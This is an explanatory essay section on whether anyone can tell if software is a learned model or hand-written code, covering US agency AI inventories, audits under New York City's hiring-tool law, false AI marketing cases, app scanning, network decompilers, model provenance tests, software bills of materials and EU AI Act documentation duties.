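The four rows illustrate why examining a program alone can't reveal its origin when the same program can be produced in more than one way. Suppose a person writes a program and a search finds an identical one. Anyone who examines only the program has the same evidence in both cases, so any consistent method, however good the tool, will give both the same verdict. An origin test requires different verdicts, so one of them will be wrong.

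In practice, different methods do produce matching results, at least for small programs. Mankowitz and colleagues also ran a search that changed a program at random, with no neural network to guide it. When they started it from a good human routine, it matched the length of AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers. Equal length doesn't prove that the code was identical. A closer match involves AlphaEvolve, which suggested removing some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips. The white paper reports that conventional design tools independently found the same improvement.

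Good performance doesn't reveal a program's origin either. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presents a straightforward C++ routine for sorting three numbers that ran about 4% faster than AlphaDev's in the author's test, despite having one more instruction. The scheduling formula has no odd decimals to suggest an optimizer, and a control engineer could easily have written the if-statement that balances the pole. The argument applies to networks too, since Lindner and colleagues say that training could in principle produce the weights that Tracr compiles.

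But the argument shows only that some programs are impossible to classify by inspection. Large networks are usually easy to recognize, and an inspector who assumes that every very large network is learned will almost never be wrong. Typing a billion weights by hand at one per second would take about 32 years, and nobody would know which values to enter. Tracr generates the weights from a program, but someone still has to write that program, and Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever produce a full language model this way.

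Code can still contain clues to its origin, such as the odd decimals on an automated scorecard. A comment explaining a business reason makes a human author more likely but doesn't prove there was one, because language models also write comments.

Finally, it concerns only the program itself. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of the programs it tried, with their scores, and a recruiter's request to a language model may survive in a chat log. Either record could settle a case that the code can't. But if a developer keeps only the finished formula, an inspector has just one line of arithmetic that anyone might have written.

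## How reliably people and tools classify real systems

In most cases, a company or agency first decides for itself whether its software counts as AI, and outsiders see only what it chooses to report. The most direct test of a legal definition would be to give officials, lawyers and engineers the same fifty systems of known origin and compare their verdicts. Nobody seems to have done this. The evidence comes instead from audits and surveys done for other purposes, and many of the mistakes recorded in them have little to do with telling learned models from conventional software.

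### Federal agencies list their own AI

A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the lists for fiscal year 2022. Twenty of 23 agencies had reported a total of 1,241 uses. GAO found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 lists, but most were clerical or concerned a project's status. Thirteen agencies left out required details such as a contact person, nine included a total of 277 research projects that did not belong on the lists, and four entered the same use twice.

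Only two agencies, the Departments of State and Homeland Security, later decided that some of the uses they had listed were not AI. State removed 15, or 1.2% of all reported uses. That share is not an error rate, because GAO reported the agencies' own corrections and did not test the software.

The revised classifications may also have been wrong. GAO's background chapter gives tax-preparation software as an example of an early kind of AI, while the White House's 2024 notes exclude systems that run only on human-defined rules. An agency that listed such a program as AI in 2022 and later removed it could have cited an official text for each decision.

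Systems that agencies fail to report are harder to count. The Small Business Administration (SBA) was one of the three agencies that reported no AI, yet it had used a machine learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans since 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that officials believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had nothing to report, which leaves open whether they misjudged the tool or the reporting rules. The agency published its first list in March 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May review of the agency, reports that officials could not say why it had published none before.

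Officials can get a system's technique wrong without misreading any definition, because they may not know what the system uses. GAO's March 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 126 active uses of AI on the IRS's list. The list left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometrics. IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me was using AI.

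Procurement staff explained that contracts describe the result the agency wants, not the technology, so a search for "AI" can miss a learned model, though an official who had tried such searches still thought them feasible. About 80% of the agency's listed uses involved a contractor to some degree. The White House now tells agencies to make vendors disclose AI where appropriate, which would show whether a product uses AI if vendors classify it correctly.

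IRS criminal investigators also left several tools off the list, even though they knew the tools used AI, because they thought the rules were unclear about commercial products.

This gives little reason to trust the totals. FedScoop reports that federal agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, 70% more than a year earlier, and some of that growth may reflect better reporting. New York City also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to a state audit described by City & State (2026).

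### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Employers have more reason than agencies to want their tools classified as not covered, because New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit for covered hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices the law requires. They searched in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Researchers then checked what the students found, and only 31% of the documents flagged as possible audits were audits.

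Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a public audit may use no hiring tool, or may believe the law does not cover the one it uses. It may also have paid for an audit and kept it private, as auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had done. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

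The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. That is a striking proportion, but the replies came from a small group that chose to answer, and the study does not break down their reasons. An employer could be right for at least three:

- It has no scoring software.
- A recruiter, not a computer, chose what the software scores and how much each item counts.
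- The score carries no more weight than some other criterion, and nobody uses it to overrule a decision.

Only the second reason depends on where the program's rules came from. The third depends on how an employer uses the tool, so two employers with identical software can correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies. The tool is covered if an employer gives a fitted score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, but not if it reverses the percentages. One employer in the study posted a bias audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

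In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law, which offers a rare comparison of two reviewers on the same material. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If each of the 17 concerned a different company, and one was the problem the city had found, the reviewers agreed on 16 of the 32 companies. If some companies had more than one problem, the reviewers agreed on more than 16.

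This shows poor reliability in judging compliance, a question that arises only after someone has classified the tool. All 32 companies had already published bias audits, so probably hardly any of them denied that the law applied. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe the disputed points as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

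The audit's findings on complaints matter more for classification, because the city mostly waited for complaints before it investigated. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. After the audit, the department agreed to use interviews, tool demonstrations and documentation reviews more often, which could show whether a computer chose the weights. But it refused to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about. An applicant rejected by a fitted checklist is unlikely to know that it was fitted, or even that there was a checklist, so an employer's misclassification of its tool could easily go uncorrected.

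That may be changing. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money and staff, and a commissioner who favours aggressive enforcement.

### Companies that claim AI they do not have

Companies tend to overstate their use of AI when the label attracts customers or investors instead of legal duties. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay $400,000 in total over false claims about their use of AI (SEC (2024)). Delphia had told clients that it used their data to improve its models, but it had not done so.

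Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app nate, told investors that AI completed users' purchases. The Justice Department alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reports that Saniger had bought some technology, but it never completed purchases consistently. Since people were doing the work, the question of whether the software was learned or conventional hardly arose. Customers saw only that their orders arrived, while the automation rate appeared on an internal dashboard to which Saniger allegedly restricted access.

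These cases show that some labels are false, but they don't show how many. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures tried to estimate this by examining 2,830 European start-ups that others had classed as AI companies. It found no evidence that AI mattered to the product in about 40% of them. Some of those start-ups had never claimed to be AI companies, and outside websites had given them the label. The firm could also have missed small learned models.

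Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement is watching for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. But fraud cases require only gross falsehoods, so none of the three cases required anyone to decide whether a logistic regression is AI.

The table sorts the findings by what actually went wrong.

| Finding | Kind of error |
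|---|---|
| State Department removed 15 uses from its list | Technique, if the second verdict was right |
| IRS left out ID.me's AI | Technique, because officials lacked the facts |
| IRS investigators left out commercial tools | Reporting rules |
| SBA reported no AI | Technique or reporting rules |
| 23 of 26 employers said the law did not apply | Unknown, and perhaps no error |
| State auditors found 17 problems where the city found one | Compliance |
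| nate claimed AI and used a call centre | Deliberate falsehood about technique |

### Scanning apps for models

The easiest way for an inspector who distrusts a label to examine the software is to search it for known machine learning components. An Android app is a compressed archive, so a script can unpack thousands of apps and look for libraries such as TensorFlow Lite, which runs small networks on phones. The script can also look for model files, which often have a recognizable file extension or begin with a fixed sequence of bytes.

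Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, scanned about 16,500 popular Android apps and found deep learning in 211. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021) describes a scan of 46,753 apps from American and Chinese stores that found 1,468 running machine learning on the phone. Of those, 41% left their model files unprotected. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the protected apps they tried, usually by capturing the model in memory while the app ran.

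Those numbers are old, and far more apps contain models now. They were minimum counts even when they were new. If an app sends a photograph to a company's server for a network there to process, a scanner misses the network, and most large models run this way. A scanner can also wrongly flag an app whose developer included a library but never used it. And because it searches for the usual packaging of learned models, it would miss SpamAssassin's fitted scores, which are stored as numbers in a text file.

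### Recovering a network from a compiled program

Some developers compile a network straight into machine code, which leaves no model file to find. Two research tools can reverse this. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) presented BTD in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*. It works in three stages:

1. A classifier, itself a learned model, looks at each function in the program and works out which network operation it performs.
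2. The tool runs the program and follows the data from one function to the next, which reveals how the operations connect.
3. It analyses the calculations symbolically to find each operation's dimensions, and reads the weights out of memory.

BTD recovered networks with millions of parameters from the output of three compilers, and the researchers could recompile the networks into programs that behaved identically to the originals. DND, which Wu, Kim and colleagues described in *DnD* (2022), recognizes operations by their underlying mathematics, so it works across different processors. It recovered its test networks perfectly from two compilers' output for three types of processor, including the kind in small household devices.

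Both tools need the compiled program, so they can't examine a model that runs on someone else's server, and they may not work on programs from a new compiler until someone extends them. Their main tests used programs that contained networks, so the results show how well the tools reconstruct a network, but not how often they would wrongly report one in ordinary software such as a payroll program.

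A recovered network also doesn't show whether its weights were learned. Tracr's sorting transformer, which nobody trained, would look like any other small transformer. In practice, the more likely mistake is to classify a learned model as conventional software. If an employer compiled the fitted hiring checklist, with its 2, 5 and 1 points, the machine code would load three small numbers and add those that apply, just as it would for the recruiter's own 3, 4 and 1. There would be no network to recover, and even a perfect decompiler would return three lines of ordinary arithmetic.

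Detectors for code written by a language model face a similar problem, with less evidence to go on. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors performed poorly. The best detector the team built reached an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of about 83 out of 100. That may be accurate enough to estimate how much of a company's code came from a model, but hardly enough to justify fining anyone over one program. Even a correct result would not show whether the model chose the program's rules or only typed rules a person had chosen.

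### Testing whether one model came from another

Other tests check whether one of two models descends from the other. These tests matter for compute thresholds and the EU's rules on modified models, but not for distinguishing learned models from conventional software, since both models are learned.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model was derived from another using only the models' outputs. They send the same prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, count how often the two produce the same next token, and compare that with the agreement between unrelated models. Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 450. The gap of 17 percentage points is nearly eight times its standard error of about 2.2 points, so it would be very unlikely to arise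 by chance.

On benchmarks with more than 600 models, the method had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. This means that 5 to 10 of every 100 models it flagged were not derived, and it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 that were. Precision would be lower in a population where derived models are rarer than in the benchmarks, because the same false-positive rate would apply to more models that are not derived.

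The evidence can be much stronger when the tester has both models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on the order of a network's internal units being arbitrary. Unit 12 in one model should resemble unit 12 in another only if both models began from the same starting weights. The test measures how well the units match, then shuffles one model's units and measures again. If the models are independent, the original order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better than all of 999 shuffles. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open models, the tests identified every related pair.

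This test mostly can't detect distillation, because a student model trained from scratch starts from its own weights, not the teacher's. The test should link DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student to the Alibaba model whose weights it started from, but not to R1, whose answers it learned from.

To identify a teacher model, researchers have to look for its patterns in the student model. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) compared texts from students with texts from several candidate teachers. Shared phrases were an unreliable guide, but patterns in the order of parts of speech carried over better. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used the student's weights and the teacher's answers, and improved on the best earlier methods by 71.2% for one set of image classifiers but only 20.0% for image generators. These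 gains are relative, so even a large gain over a weak method can still leave many errors.

The developer of a teacher model can hide a statistical watermark in advance in all the text the model writes. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that training a student model on such text leaves a trace, which they could detect with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. However, a regulator can't add the watermark afterwards, and the test works only for someone who knows how the watermark was made.

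| Method | Access needed | Reported result | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| App scan | The app's files | Machine learning in 1,468 of 46,753 apps | Models on servers, fitted numbers in code |
| BTD and DND | The compiled program | Nearly exact recovery of test networks | Who set the weights, fitted numbers in code |
| Comparing answers | Replies from both models | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | A parent that nobody thought to test |
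| Comparing weights | Both models' weights | Every related pair among 210 | A student trained from scratch |
| Distillation test | Student's weights, teacher's replies | Better than earlier methods, by widely varying amounts | A teacher that nobody thought to test |

### What the records would contain

No tool can recover the origin of three small numbers, so an inspector has to rely on the developer's records. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices can ask for such records before they approve a product. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. This must describe how the developer built the system, any pre-trained parts from other companies, the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimize. It must also describe the training data, including where they came from and how people labelled them. For the fitted checklist, the documentation would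 cover the 600 past hires and the regression.

A provider of hiring or credit-scoring software checks its own compliance, without an outside examiner, and keeps the documentation for ten years. Few outsiders would read it without a reason. Once the high-risk rules apply, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the EU AI Act, can demand the documentation and the training data. They can see source code only if they have tried other checks or found them insufficient.

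An authority that had the data could rerun the regression on the 600 records and check whether it returns 2, 5 and 1. This would also test an employer's claim that a recruiter had chosen those points. If each item can carry 0 to 10 points, there are 1,331 possible checklists, so an exact match with the regression's answer would be suspicious. It would not be proof, because an experienced recruiter might well choose sensible weights too. The check becomes impractical for a large network, because retraining costs too much and may not produce the same result.

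### Ingredient lists for software

Many software companies already keep a list of each product's components, called a software bill of materials, mainly to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two leading formats now cover learned models. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added machine learning models as a component type in 2023. An entry can include the model's architecture, its datasets and the kind of training, such as supervised or reinforcement learning. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added separate profiles for AI and datasets in 2024, and can record which datasets a model was trained on.

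An official with an honest and complete list could classify most products in minutes. The list can include a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which lets the official confirm that the model in the product is the one on the list. The official can't use the checksum to confirm that the description of the model's training is true.

A bigger difficulty is that these lists can be incomplete. Developers usually generate them with tools that read a program's package files and find libraries much as an app scanner does. If an analyst runs the regression in one program and types 2, 5 and 1 into another, the second program has no model file and no machine learning library. The tool will list it as ordinary software unless the analyst adds an entry by hand. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a bill of materials for most software products, learned or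 not, and authorities will be able to ask for it. But the Act requires the bill to cover only the main software components, not training data or the source of a number.

### When the records are missing

A provider of a high-risk AI system commits a breach by having no technical documentation, so the authority does not need to prove anything about how the system was made. The authority can order the provider to correct the breach and, if the provider does not, take the system off the market. Giving authorities false information carries a fine of up to 1% of worldwide turnover, separate from the fines for breaking the high-risk rules.

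All of this applies only if the product is an AI system. A provider that accepts that its product is one, but considers it not to be high-risk despite a listed use, must write down why. The Act doesn't require a company to explain in writing why it decided that its software isn't AI. An employer's supplier who says that a recruiter chose 2, 5 and 1 therefore has no duty under the Act to keep any records, including the recruiter's notes and the regression's output. An official who asks for the file and gets nothing can't tell whether the supplier broke the law or the law didn't apply, just as the Cornell students couldn't tell when they found no audit.
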